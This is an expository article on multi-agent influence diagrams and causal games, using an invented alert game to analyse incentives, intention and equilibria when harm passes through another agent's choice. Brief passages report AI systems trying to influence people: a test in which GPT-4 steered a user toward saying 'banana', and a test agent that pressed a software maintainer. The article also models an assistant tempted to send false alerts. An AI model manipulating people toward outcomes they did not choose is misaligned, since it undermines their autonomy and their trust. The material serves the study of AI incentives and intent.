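# Harm through another agent's choice in multi-agent influence diagrams and structural causal games

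## Background: causes, decisions and games in one diagram

Multi-agent influence diagrams and structural causal games are graphical models of situations in which several decision-makers act and the result for each can depend on what the others do. Each combines a diagram of variables and arrows with probabilities and payoffs, and the diagram includes both physical causes and people's choices. This makes the models suitable for studying cases where one agent's action leads to harm only because of what another agent then chooses. Such cases arise when one party advises, informs or tempts another. For example, a broker might pass on a rumour that harms a client only because the client decides to sell.

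An *intervening agent* is an agent whose decision lies on a causal path between an earlier agent's act and an outcome. The client is one. Unlike a fuse, she may adapt. If she learns that the broker passes on every rumour, true or false, she will stop reacting. The effect of a single message therefore depends on which rumours the broker generally passes on and on what the client believes about that. Predicting the harm, or working out how much of it is due to the broker, requires both causal modelling and game theory. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) combines the two in a formal framework.

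### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, and X is called a *parent* of Y. A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as X → Y → Z. Most causal graphs are acyclic, meaning no directed path leads from a variable back to itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), whether X is a direct cause of Y depends on which variables the model includes. Adding a variable that carries the influence from X to Y may mean that X is no longer a direct cause. This matters for harm that passes through another person. In the broker's case, a diagram that omits the client's decision has an arrow straight from the message to the loss. The diagram is correct at that level of detail, but it can't be used to analyze who chose what.

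A *structural causal model* adds, for each variable, an equation that sets its value as a function of its parents. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times a variable for whether there is meat on the grill. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter on and the meat in place, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat. To represent uncertainty, the modeller puts all the randomness in background variables, called exogenous variables, and keeps the equations deterministic. Hammond and colleagues give each variable exactly one exogenous variable of its own and assume that these are independent.

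An *intervention* overrides one equation and leaves the others unchanged. It is usually written with the *do-operator* from Judea Pearl's work on causality. For example, do(Flame = 1) replaces the equation for the flame with the constant 1. On the graph, this cuts every arrow into the flame. The gas level stays at 3, since the intervention changes nothing upstream, and the meat comes out rare.

Setting a variable is different from observing its value. A low flame is a reason to suspect that somebody turned the knob down, but a person who sets the flame low by other means learns nothing about the knob. Counterfactual questions combine observing and setting, such as "Given that the meat was well done, how would it have come out on a low flame?" To answer this in a structural causal model, we use the observation to update the probabilities of the background variables, then intervene to set the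 flame low, then compute the result in the altered model.

### Adding decisions, for one agent and then for several

An *influence diagram* extends such a graph to include an agent who makes decisions. Chance nodes represent what the agent does not control, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent the agent's payoffs. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when choosing, and a missing arrow means that the agent does not.

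*Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates the first use of influence diagrams to 1973, when analysts modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to measure the value of information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had collected. The conflicts had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree, in which every possible sequence of events has its own branch. Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (1984, reprinted 2005) presented the method as a description that computers can process and people with no technical training can read.

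Koller and Milch (2001) extended influence diagrams to several agents in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. They credit Shachter with seeing this possibility in 1986, and add that the idea then seems to have gone undeveloped. Their *multi-agent influence diagram*, or MAID, is a directed acyclic graph of chance, decision and utility nodes in which the decisions and utilities belong to several agents.

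In their first example, whether one agent's action causes harm depends partly on another agent's choice. Alice is considering building a patio, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard would block its view of the ocean. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who lowers the chance that it dies over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing.

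Koller and Milch wanted to solve games faster, not to study harm. In another of their examples, landowners along a new road choose what to build, each seeing only what stands immediately to the north. With four landowners and three possible values for each variable, the game tree has 6,561 end points, and the table that a standard solver would need has about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. The MAID grows only in proportion to the number of landowners, and they solved a version with 34 landowners by breaking the diagram into small pieces. In the journal article of the same title, Koller and Milch (2003) argue more broadly that the traditional ways of writing down a game hide much of its structure. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) later added finer tests for which equilibria are plausible, and open-source software for computing them.

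A MAID is not necessarily a causal model. An arrow between two chance nodes may represent only a statistical dependence, in which case the diagram can't be used to work out what would happen under an intervention. Hammond and colleagues addressed this in their 2023 article with two definitions. A *causal game* is a MAID whose arrows represent causes whatever the agents decide to do, so the do-operator is meaningful in it. A *structural causal game* is a MAID that becomes a structural causal model once every agent has settled on a way of behaving, so it also supports counterfactuals. Until then, only the decision variables lack equations.

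### Decision rules, best responses and equilibrium

A *decision rule* gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe. An agent's *policy* is the set of its decision rules, one for each decision it makes. A rule is *pure* if it gives one action probability 1 for each thing the agent might observe.

Once every agent has a policy, each decision node behaves like a chance node. We can then find the probability of any complete course of events by multiplying together the probability of each variable's value given the values of its parents. An agent's *expected utility* is its average payoff over all courses of events, weighted by their probabilities.

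A *best response* is a policy that maximizes an agent's expected utility given the other agents' policies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give an example about deterrence. One side, the deterrer, threatens retaliation and either means it or is bluffing. The adversary attacks or holds back without knowing which. If the adversary attacks a deterrer who means it, both sides lose 1,000. If it attacks a bluffer, it gains 1 and the bluffer loses 1. If it holds back, a deterrer who means it gains 1 and the adversary loses 1, while with a bluffer both sides get 0. The game has two equilibria in pure policies. Either the deterrer means it and the adversary holds back, or the deterrer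 bluffs and the adversary attacks. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to choose between them, so it does not determine whether an attack occurs.

Predicting behaviour from an equilibrium also means assuming that people reason carefully, and they may not. Vonk and colleagues acknowledge the old dispute over whether agents are rational enough for game theory to apply to them, but set it aside. A prediction from one of these diagrams is only as reliable as the assumption about how the agents choose.

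### The alert game

The *alert game* is an invented example with two agents, small enough to work out by hand. It does not come from a published source, and all numbers computed from it are illustrations, not research findings.

A piece of bad news about a company is true with probability 1/4. Only an assistant, which could be a person or a program, sees whether it is true. The assistant sends an alert or stays silent. A trader who owns shares in the company sees only whether an alert came, then sells or holds. Selling earns the trader 4 if the news is true and loses 4 if it is false. Holding earns 0.

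The assistant gets 3 whenever the trader sells, with or without an alert. It loses 3 for sending a false alert (one sent when the news is false), even if the trader ignores it. There are two variants. In the *costly* version, the assistant also loses 1 for every alert, true or false, and in the *paid* version it also gains 2 for every alert. Every sale harms a third party, and nobody's utility includes that loss.

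| News | Assistant | Trader | Assistant's payoff (basic) | Assistant's payoff (costly) | Assistant's payoff (paid) | Trader's payoff | Harm to third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | alert | sell | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | yes |
| true | alert | hold | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | no |
| true | silence | sell | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| true | silence | hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| false | alert | sell | 0 | −1 | 2 | −4 | yes |
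| false | alert | hold | −3 | −4 | −1 | 0 | no |
| false | silence | sell | 3 | 3 | 3 | −4 | yes |
| false | silence | hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The assistant's and the trader's interests only partly overlap. The trader wants to sell only if the news is true. The assistant benefits from a sale whether or not the news is true, and only the penalty for false alerts gives it a reason to be honest.

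As a MAID, the game has six nodes:

- S, a chance node for whether the news is true. It has no parents.
- A, the assistant's decision to alert or stay silent. Its parent is S.
- T, the trader's decision to sell or hold. Its parent is A.
- H, a chance node for whether the third party suffers the loss. Its parent is T.
- U₁, the assistant's utility. Its parents are S, A and T.
- U₂, the trader's utility. Its parents are S and T.

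The diagram has eight arrows: S → A, A → T, T → H, S → U₁, A → U₁, T → U₁, S → U₂ and T → U₂. There is no arrow from S to T, because the trader cannot check the news. There is also no arrow from A to U₂, so an alert is useful to the trader only as information. The arrow A → T represents what the trader sees, and it is the only way the assistant can affect what the trader does.

Without H, this diagram has the same structure as a well-known signalling problem, which Hammond and colleagues use as their running example. A worker who knows whether he is hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system observes his education but not his temperament. Koller and Milch use a similar card game, in which one player looks at a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. In all of these, the second agent has to infer what the first agent knows from what the first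 agent does.

Write α(a | s) for the assistant's decision rule and τ(t | a) for the trader's. The probability that the news is s, the assistant does a and the trader does t is then

Pr(s, a, t) = Pr(s) × α(a | s) × τ(t | a).

Each agent makes one decision after seeing one of two possible observations, so it has four pure rules and infinitely many random ones. To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the assistant sends an alert exactly when the news is true, and the trader ignores alerts and tosses a coin to decide whether to sell. The trader sells half the time, so its expected utility is ½ × (¼ × 4 − ¾ × 4) = −1. The assistant's expected utility is ½ × 3 = 1.5 in the basic version, and the third party suffers the loss with probability ½. This pair of rules is not an equilibrium, because against the same assistant, a trader who sells after an alert and otherwise holds would have an expected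 utility of ¼ × 4 = 1.

The same honest assistant shows the difference between observing an alert and intervening to set it. If the trader sees an alert in the ordinary game, the news is certainly true. Under do(A = alert), something outside the game forces the alert, so the probability that the news is true stays at its prior of 1/4. A trader who does not know about the intervention will interpret the alert as though the assistant had chosen to send it.

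We assume both agents know all the numbers in the game, including the payments to the assistant. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that ordinary MAIDs cannot in general represent agents who hold different beliefs about which game they are playing. We would need a richer model to represent a trader who wrongly thinks the assistant earns nothing from sales.

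The only directed path from the alert to the harm is A → T → H. A also has an arrow to U₁, but that path ends there because utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. The assistant's act can therefore affect the third party's loss only through the trader's decision. Under do(T = hold), the alert cannot cause the harm, and under do(T = sell), the harm occurs whether or not the assistant sends the alert.

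Alice's poison can kill the tree by making it sick, whether or not Bob calls the doctor. Bob's decision about the doctor is a second route, which can only lower the danger. Alice may well get her view without any action by Bob, whereas harm to the third party requires the trader to act.

The node H, the third party's loss, has no outgoing arrows. Neither agent observes the loss before choosing, and neither gains or suffers from it, so deleting H would leave every best response and every equilibrium unchanged. How often the third party loses is a by-product of the strategies that the assistant and the trader choose in response to each other.

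## When an agent has an incentive to influence another agent's decision

In the alert game, whether the assistant has a reason to influence the trader's decision depends on what the assistant earns from a sale and how the trader reacts to alerts. Everitt, Fox and colleagues favour this kind of analysis in *Incentives from a causal perspective* because it helps predict what a system will do without a full understanding of its internal workings.

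### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can influence that variable and its influence contributes to its utility. An older concept, the intervention incentive, required only that a change in the variable affect the agent's utility. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under the older concept, a chess program would always have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about.

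Their definition uses a *nested counterfactual*, which is one hypothetical inside another. They give the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. Suppose she doesn't. We first work out what attendance would have been if she had, and then what the test results would have been with that attendance but with the lecture still offline. The difference between those results and the actual ones is the part of the effect of putting the lecture online that passes through attendance.

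In general, let X(d) be the value that X would take if the agent chose d. Let U(X(d)) be the agent's utility if X took that value while the agent kept to its actual choice. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some observation o that the agent might make and some alternative decision d for which

E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Either side may be larger, because the agent might lose something by giving up its influence on X, or might gain something if it could have a different influence on X without the other consequences of choosing d. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe the idea informally by asking whether the agent's choice of influence on X would matter if it could make that choice separately from the other effects of its decision.

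Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to one of the agent's utility nodes. A diagram admits an incentive if the incentive exists for at least one set of probabilities and payoffs that fits the diagram.

Without such a path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so the two sides of the formula are always equal. If there is such a path, we can let the decision be 0 or 1 and have every later variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. The best choice is then 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under 0, the utility falls to 0, so the incentive exists.

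The test requires every arrow in the diagram to be causal. Some older work on influence diagrams required only the effects of decisions to be causal. *Agent Incentives* (2021) includes an example in which two diagrams of the same situation both meet this weaker requirement, but only the fully causal one gives the right incentives.

### Applying the test to a game

The usual way to extend this to several agents is to fix the policies of all but one. The other agents' decisions then behave like chance nodes, which leaves a one-decision problem where only paths to the remaining agent's own utility count.

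The path A → T → U₁ runs through the trader's decision, T, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on T for the assistant. No path runs from H, the third party's loss, to U₁, so the assistant cannot have an instrumental control incentive on H, whatever the model's parameters.

The table compares two rules for the trader in the version where the assistant loses 1 for every alert. The last column shows what the assistant would get if it made its best choice but the trader reacted as though the assistant had made the other one.

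| Trader's rule | News | Assistant's best choice | Payoff | Payoff with the trader's other reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sells only after an alert | true | alert | 2 | −1 |
| sells only after an alert | false | silence | 0 | 3 |
| always holds | true | silence | 0 | 0 |
| always holds | false | silence | 0 | 0 |

If the trader sells on alerts, the last two columns differ, so the assistant has the incentive to influence the trader's decision. When the news is true, the assistant uses its influence and gets 3 from the sale, which it would not get otherwise. When the news is false, a sale would still be worth 3, but the assistant could only get it by sending a false alert, which would reduce its payoff by 4. It therefore stays silent, although it still has the incentive.

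If the trader always holds, the trader reacts the same way to an alert as to silence. The assistant therefore cannot influence T, so it has no instrumental control incentive on T. The graph is the same in both cases.

We can also calculate how strong the incentive is. Suppose the trader sells with probability p after an alert and q after silence. Swapping one reaction for the other changes the assistant's expected payoff by 3 × (p − q), up or down, so the incentive exists whenever p and q differ. In the costly version, a true alert is worth sending only if 3 × (p − q) is greater than 1. If p is 1/4 and q is 0, the influence is worth only 0.75, so the assistant never sends an alert even though it has the incentive.

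Both rows of behaviour in the table come from Nash equilibria. In one, the assistant sends an alert exactly when the news is true, and the trader sells exactly when an alert comes. In the other, the assistant stays silent and the trader always holds. Without alerts, the trader would lose 2 on average by selling, so holding is a best response. The equilibrium therefore determines which of the possible incentives shown by the graph actually exist. The next section discusses why the costly game has more than one equilibrium and whether both are plausible.

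The lack of an incentive on the third party's loss does little to protect the third party. Carey and colleagues warn that a missing incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. In the alert game, every sale harms the third party, so the sale is a perfect proxy for the loss. An assistant that earned 3 for each loss instead of each sale would behave the same way.

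### What fixing the other policies leaves out

Fixing the trader's rule means assuming that the trader won't change it, whatever the assistant does. This assumption can mislead us, as it does in the paid version, where the assistant also gains 2 for every alert. If the trader sells on alerts, the assistant gets 5 for a true alert, 2 for a false one and nothing for staying silent, so its best policy is to send an alert every time. With the trader's rule fixed, we would predict with certainty that the trader sells and the third party is harmed.

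But an alert that always comes carries no information. The trader would be selling with only a 1/4 chance that the news was true, would lose 2 on average, and would do better to ignore alerts. The calculation correctly gives the assistant's best response to this rule, but it poorly predicts what happens once the trader understands how the assistant behaves.

An agent's decision rule can also influence a decision that another agent makes earlier. The assistant moves before the trader, so there is no path from the trader's decision to the assistant's, and the trader can have no instrumental control incentive on A. But if the assistant in the costly version knows that the trader always holds, it will send no alerts. The trader's general rule affects the assistant's behaviour, although no single decision to hold could. A diagram needs nodes for the decision rules as well as the decisions to represent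 this. A *mechanised game* adds these nodes and shows which of them each agent's choice of rule depends on.

We can therefore look for a path from the assistant's decision to the trader's to determine whether a particular alert can be useful. This is not enough to determine whether the assistant benefits from a reputation for honesty, because a reputation works by changing the trader's decision rule.

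### When incentives depend on other decisions

The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale when one agent makes several decisions. Its incentive at one of them may depend on what it does at the others. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter that extends the 2021 conference paper to journal length, distinguishes four versions of an incentive at a given decision:

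- *A-pre-optimal*: the incentive exists whatever policy the agent follows at its other decisions.
- *A-optimal*: it exists under every optimal policy.
- *E-optimal*: it exists under at least one optimal policy.
- *E-pre-optimal*: it exists under at least one policy, optimal or not.

A stands for "all" and E for "exists". Each version implies the one below it. The versions also apply to other kinds of incentive, including the impact incentive described below.

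Carey illustrates them with a lock that opens on the combination 9, 9. The agent enters one digit and then another, and gets 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If the first digit is 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second, because only a second 9 will open the lock. If the first digit is 8, no second digit will open it. Every optimal policy starts with 9, so the incentive is A-optimal. It is not A-pre-optimal, because some policies start with another digit.

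We can still use the path test to check whether the weakest version is possible, by treating the agent's other decisions as chance nodes and looking for a path. If there is no path, all four versions are impossible. If there is one, the weakest version is possible, but we may not be able to tell from the graph alone whether the stronger ones hold.

In a footnote, Carey compares these distinctions to statements about games that hold in every Nash equilibrium or in at least one. In the costly alert game, the assistant's incentive over the trader exists in at least one equilibrium, but not in every one. The comparison is limited because an agent that opens a lock alone chooses both digits for the same purpose, so it has no reason to enter 8. The trader's interests differ from the assistant's, and the trader may have a good reason to follow a rule that leaves the assistant without influence.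 No policy for the pair is simply "optimal", so we have to say which equilibrium we mean.

### Impact incentives and side effects

An instrumental control incentive covers only influence that serves the agent's utility, so it leaves out side effects. Carey adds the *impact incentive* to include them. We choose a baseline policy, a measure of the distance between two values of a variable, and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on the variable if every optimal policy moves it, on average, by more than the threshold from the value it would have had under the baseline.

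A diagram admits an impact incentive on W exactly when W and a utility node are both downstream of the decision. This graphical test is also wider, since W need not lie on a path to the utility.

The third party's loss meets this test because the assistant's decision leads to both H and U₁. Suppose the trader in the costly version sells on alerts, and the baseline is an assistant that never sends one. The third party never loses under the baseline, but under the assistant's optimal policy it loses whenever the news is true, which is a quarter of the time. If the distance is 1 whenever the two outcomes differ and 0 otherwise, the average distance is 1/4, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1/4. If the trader always holds, the average distance is 0 and there is no impact incentive.

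The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline assistant always sends an alert, the third party loses every time, whereas the optimal policy spares it three times out of four. The average distance is then 3/4, which is larger than before even though the optimal policy does less harm than the baseline, because an impact incentive measures how much difference the agent makes, whether for better or worse.

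We could try to reduce the impact with a penalty that grows with the distance from the baseline, but Carey points out that this gives the agent a new instrumental control incentive. In the alert game, the penalty would add an arrow from H to U₁, giving the assistant a reason to keep the third party's loss close to the baseline. A later section deals with removing an incentive by changing which effects the agent gets credit for.

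Whether an effect is instrumental or a side effect may depend on which part of a system we treat as the agent. Carey discusses a learning program that estimates the reward for each possible action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as the agent, it acts to obtain reward and may have an instrumental control incentive on the next state of its environment. If we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the change in the environment becomes a side effect, because the estimate does not depend on what happens after the action. The program behaves the same way in both cases, and any harm may be just as finely tuned to its objective. The absence of an instrumental control incentive is therefore weak evidence of safety unless there are good reasons for defining the agent that way.

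### Why the other agent would react

The path test takes the trader's reaction to alerts as given. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, took a different approach. They looked for the patterns of paths in a MAID that could make an agent care which action it takes, and found four:

- *Direct effect*: the agent affects its own utility without any need for another agent's decision. Alice's poison, which can kill Bob's tree whether or not he calls the tree doctor, is an example.
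- *Manipulation*: the agent affects its own utility through another agent's action, by changing that agent's payoffs. An assistant that offered the trader a bonus for selling would be doing this.
- *Signalling*: the agent knows something that another agent wants to know, and the other agent's decision affects its utility. It can choose its action with an eye to what the other agent will infer.
- *Revealing-denying*: the agent controls whether another agent gets access to some information. An assistant that decided whether to open the company's accounts to the trader would fit here.

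The alert is signalling, because the assistant knows whether the news is true, the trader wants to know, and the assistant gains from a sale. It is not manipulation in this technical sense, because the alert has no effect on the trader's payoffs. It is also not revealing-denying, because the trader never sees the news and must infer it from the alert. The assistant's decision also has a direct effect, because sending an alert reduces the assistant's payoff.

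These labels differ from everyday usage. Most people would call a false alert manipulative, but here it counts as signalling. An openly offered bonus counts as manipulation, although it need not deceive anyone.

Pfeffer and Gal prove that their four patterns cover every case in which an agent cares about its decision, provided that agents use *well-distinguishing strategies*, in which an agent treats two situations differently only if the difference matters. They also show that wherever one of the patterns occurs, the agent does care for some choice of numbers in the model. As with the path test, a pattern in the graph shows only that the agent may care.

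Suppose we remove the arrow from S to A, so that the assistant no longer knows whether the news is true. The path A → T → U₁ remains, and the diagram still admits an instrumental control incentive on the trader's decision. The assistant has that incentive if we fix the trader's policy to sell on alerts. But the assistant now has no information to signal, so an alert would leave the probability that the news is true at 1/4, and a trader who thought about it would have no reason to react. This is why the condition on strategies matters. Pfeffer and Gal's approach includes the second agent's reasons for paying attention, which we lose when we fix its policy and analyze only the first agent.

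*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an algorithm for finding these patterns in a MAID. If a decision is not part of any pattern, we can ignore it when calculating a Nash equilibrium, which in some games saves an exponential amount of time.

### Intending, foreseeing and merely affecting a choice

An incentive describes what an agent could gain from influencing something, but not why the agent acted as it did. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, an agent intended an outcome that its action brought about if making some alternative action certain to bring about the same outcome would make that alternative just as good for the agent.

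In the first example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys someone else's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it, although he knew about it.

The formal definition compares the agent's actual policy π with an alternative π̂ that it could have followed. Let Y be a set of variables that includes the outcome, and let W be a set of random circumstances in which the outcome occurs. The agent intended the outcome in those circumstances if, for some alternative π̂,

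E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held in W at its values under π],

and no smaller choice of Y or W would do. Ward and colleagues let W differ from one variable in Y to another, but a single W is enough here.

Allowing Y to contain several variables covers people who act for several reasons at once. If a woman gives to charity to help others, impress her friends and reduce her tax, and no single reason would have been enough, she intends all three outcomes. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that outcome, because Y must be as small as possible. Keeping W small excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway. In another of their examples, a spy signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a submarine misses the signal and wanders into the mines by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause it to go there.

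Ward and colleagues define intention for a single decision, so to apply their definition to the alert game we must again fix the trader's rule. Suppose the trader sells when alerted in the costly version. An assistant that sends only true alerts then has an expected payoff of 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, while one that never sends an alert gets 0. If the trader were certain to sell when the news is true, even without an alert, the silent assistant would get 1/4 × 3 = 3/4. This is more than 1/2, so the assistant that sends true alerts intends the trader to sell. If we instead guarantee the third party's loss but not the sale, the silent assistant still gets 0, so the assistant that sends true alerts does not intend the loss.

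Carey proposes a companion definition that removes influence from the actual policy instead of adding it to the alternative. If the trader held regardless of what the assistant did, sending true alerts would have an expected payoff of −1/4, which is worse than staying silent. The assistant therefore counts as intending the sale under this definition too.

Both definitions have the same path test as the instrumental control incentive, but the results can differ in a particular case. When the news is false, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over the trader's decision, but it stays silent and the trader holds. The assistant does not stay silent in order to make the trader hold, and would have preferred a sale.

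This lets us distinguish three relations an agent can have to another person's choice. In the costly version, the assistant *intends* the sale, because the sale is its reason for sending the alert.

Suppose instead that the assistant gets 2 for a true alert, loses 3 for a false one, and earns nothing from sales, so there is no longer an arrow from T to U₁. The assistant still sends an alert exactly when the news is true. It foresees that the trader will sell but does not intend the sale, and the diagram still admits an impact incentive on the trader's decision. Ward and colleagues note that the law has a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. Their definition excludes these side effects.

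Finally, suppose this assistant believes it is writing to an archive that nobody reads, but the trader reads every entry. The assistant *merely affects* the trader's choice, because the real diagram has an arrow from A to T that is missing from the assistant's own picture of the situation.

The third party loses a quarter of the time in all three cases. The cases differ in what the assistant earns and believes, so nobody could tell them apart from a record of alerts, sales and losses alone. The section on responsibility covers whether this difference should affect the assistant's share of the blame.

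Because intention depends on beliefs, an agent may try to influence someone who was never going to give way. If the trader always holds but the assistant expects a sale, the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on the trader's decision, yet it sends the alert to bring about a sale. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test agent that pressed a software maintainer, who refused. Such a refusal can prevent the effect, but it does not show that the agent did not intend it.

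We usually can't inspect an agent's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses optimally after every such intervention and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

The test was tried on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, which was told to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, it simply agreed that this was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple, it still hinted. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

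The test can also give the wrong answer if the sentence meant to guarantee an outcome gives the model other new information. GPT-4 translated a set of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about, but the test result would imply that it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. A test on the trader's decision would have the same problem if the assistant could tell from the guarantee that someone was watching.

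## How the choice of equilibrium changes the predicted harm

In the costly alert game, the third party loses a quarter of the time in equilibria where the trader sells on true alerts, but never loses in those where the assistant stays silent. An *equilibrium refinement* is an extra condition that discards some Nash equilibria as implausible, so whether the model predicts any harm depends on which refinement we accept.

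### Solving the costly game

In the costly version, the assistant gets −1 from sending a false alert even if the trader responds by selling, while silence gives it at least 0. So in any equilibrium, the assistant sends only true alerts, if it sends any.

Suppose the assistant sometimes sends an alert. The trader can infer from an alert that the news is true, so it sells. After silence, the probability that the news is true is at most 1/4, so the trader holds. The assistant then gets 2 from a true alert and 0 from silence, so it sends an alert every time the news is true. In this *alert equilibrium*, the third party loses with probability 1/4.

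Now suppose the assistant never sends an alert. The trader learns nothing from silence, so it holds. If the trader would sell with probability p after an alert, a true alert would be worth 3p − 1 to the assistant, so silence is a best response when p is at most 1/3. The trader's plan doesn't reduce its own payoff, because no alert is ever sent. There is one such *silent equilibrium* for each p from 0 to 1/3, and the third party never loses in any of them.

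The assistant and the trader both prefer the alert equilibrium, where their expected utilities are 0.5 and 1, to a silent one, where each gets 0. Only the third party is better off with silence, so we can't expect the two agents to settle on it out of shared interest.

### Subgames and empty threats

The silent equilibria depend on the trader's plan for a situation that never arises. Nash equilibrium places almost no restrictions on such plans, so they can include threats that an agent would not want to carry out. Reinhard Selten introduced *subgame perfect equilibrium* to rule out these empty threats.

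Hammond and colleagues illustrate the problem with two self-driving taxis that stop, one after the other, outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one next door. In one Nash equilibrium, the second taxi's policy is to stop at the expensive hotel whatever the first taxi does, so the first taxi stops at the cheap one. If the first taxi stopped at the expensive hotel instead, the second would earn 2 by stopping there too and 3 by going to the cheap one. The threat works only because the first taxi avoids the expensive hotel, so the second never has to carry it out. The game has three Nash equilibria in pure policies, and only one is subgame perfect.

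A *subgame* is a part of a game that we can solve without knowing what the agents do in the rest of it. In a game tree, a subgame is a branch together with everything that follows from it, provided that no agent inside the branch could mistake its position for one outside. In a MAID, we select a set of variables that meets two conditions:

- If the set contains a decision, it also contains every variable whose probabilities or decision rule could change which choice is best there. (For decision rules, this is *strategic relevance*.)
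- If the set contains two variables, it also contains every variable on a directed path between them.

Each way of fixing the values of the variables outside the set then gives one subgame. A set of policies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that the agents could reach under some policies. To find such policies, we can solve the smallest subgames first, treat their decisions as chance nodes from then on, and work up to the larger ones.

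A MAID can have more subgames than the matching game tree when an agent can't see something that is irrelevant to its choice. Hammond and colleagues change their hiring problem so that the firm cares only about a worker's education, which its system can observe. In the tree, the system still can't tell the lazy worker's branch from the hard-working one's, so no smaller branch counts as a subgame. In the MAID, no arrow runs from temperament to the firm's profit, so we can solve the hiring decision separately for each level of education. Three smaller sets of variables in the diagram each give two subgames.

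Suppose we change the alert game in the same way, so that a manager pays the trader 1 for selling after an alert and fines it 1 for selling after silence, whether or not the news is true. There is still a Nash equilibrium in which the assistant stays silent and the trader plans to hold after an alert. In the MAID, the trader's decision and payoff now form a subgame in which holding after an alert is a mistake, so the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. In the tree, we cannot separate the trader's decision into a subgame because the trader does not know whether the news is true, so the same equilibrium is subgame perfect. Requiring subgame perfection could therefore rule out a prediction of no harm in the MAID but not in the tree, although both describe the same game.

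Apart from this, the two representations agree. Hammond and colleagues prove that converting between a MAID and a tree, in either direction, preserves the Nash equilibria and the trembling hand perfect equilibria described below. A subgame perfect equilibrium of the MAID is always subgame perfect in the tree, but an equilibrium can be subgame perfect in the tree and not in the MAID. Their earlier article includes a MAID that has four smaller subgames, while its tree has no smaller subgames. In that example, we can solve an early decision without knowing how the other agent will make a later one.

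### When an equilibrium exists

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in *mixed policies*, where each agent chooses a complete plan at random before play starts. The policies in a MAID are usually *behavioural*, where the agent randomizes separately at each decision. If an agent forgets what it did earlier, the game may not have an equilibrium in behavioural policies.

In an invented example, a courier hides the two halves of a map on consecutive days, each in the attic or the cellar. By the second day she has forgotten where she put the first half. A thief then searches one of the two places. The courier wins if both halves are together and the thief looks in the wrong place. Otherwise the thief wins. If she always uses the attic, the thief will search there. If she tosses a coin each day, she will separate the halves half the time, and she would do better to settle on one place. The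 game has no equilibrium in behavioural policies. If she could toss a single coin beforehand and follow it on both days, there would be an equilibrium in which she wins half the time.

The courier lacks *sufficient recall*. An agent has sufficient recall if its decision rules do not depend on each other in a circle. Here the best rule for today depends on the rule for tomorrow, and vice versa. *Perfect recall* is a stronger condition that requires the agent to remember all its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them.

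If every agent in a MAID has sufficient recall, there is at least one Nash equilibrium and at least one subgame perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies. If even one agent lacks sufficient recall, there may be no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, and there may be no subgame perfect equilibrium even in mixed policies.

Fox's doctoral thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (2024), extends the analysis to forgetful agents and to absent-minded ones, who can't tell whether they have already faced the same decision. The standard example of absent-mindedness is a driver passing two motorway exits that look alike. Fox solves such games with mixed policies and two types of correlated equilibrium, in which choices can depend on a shared random signal.

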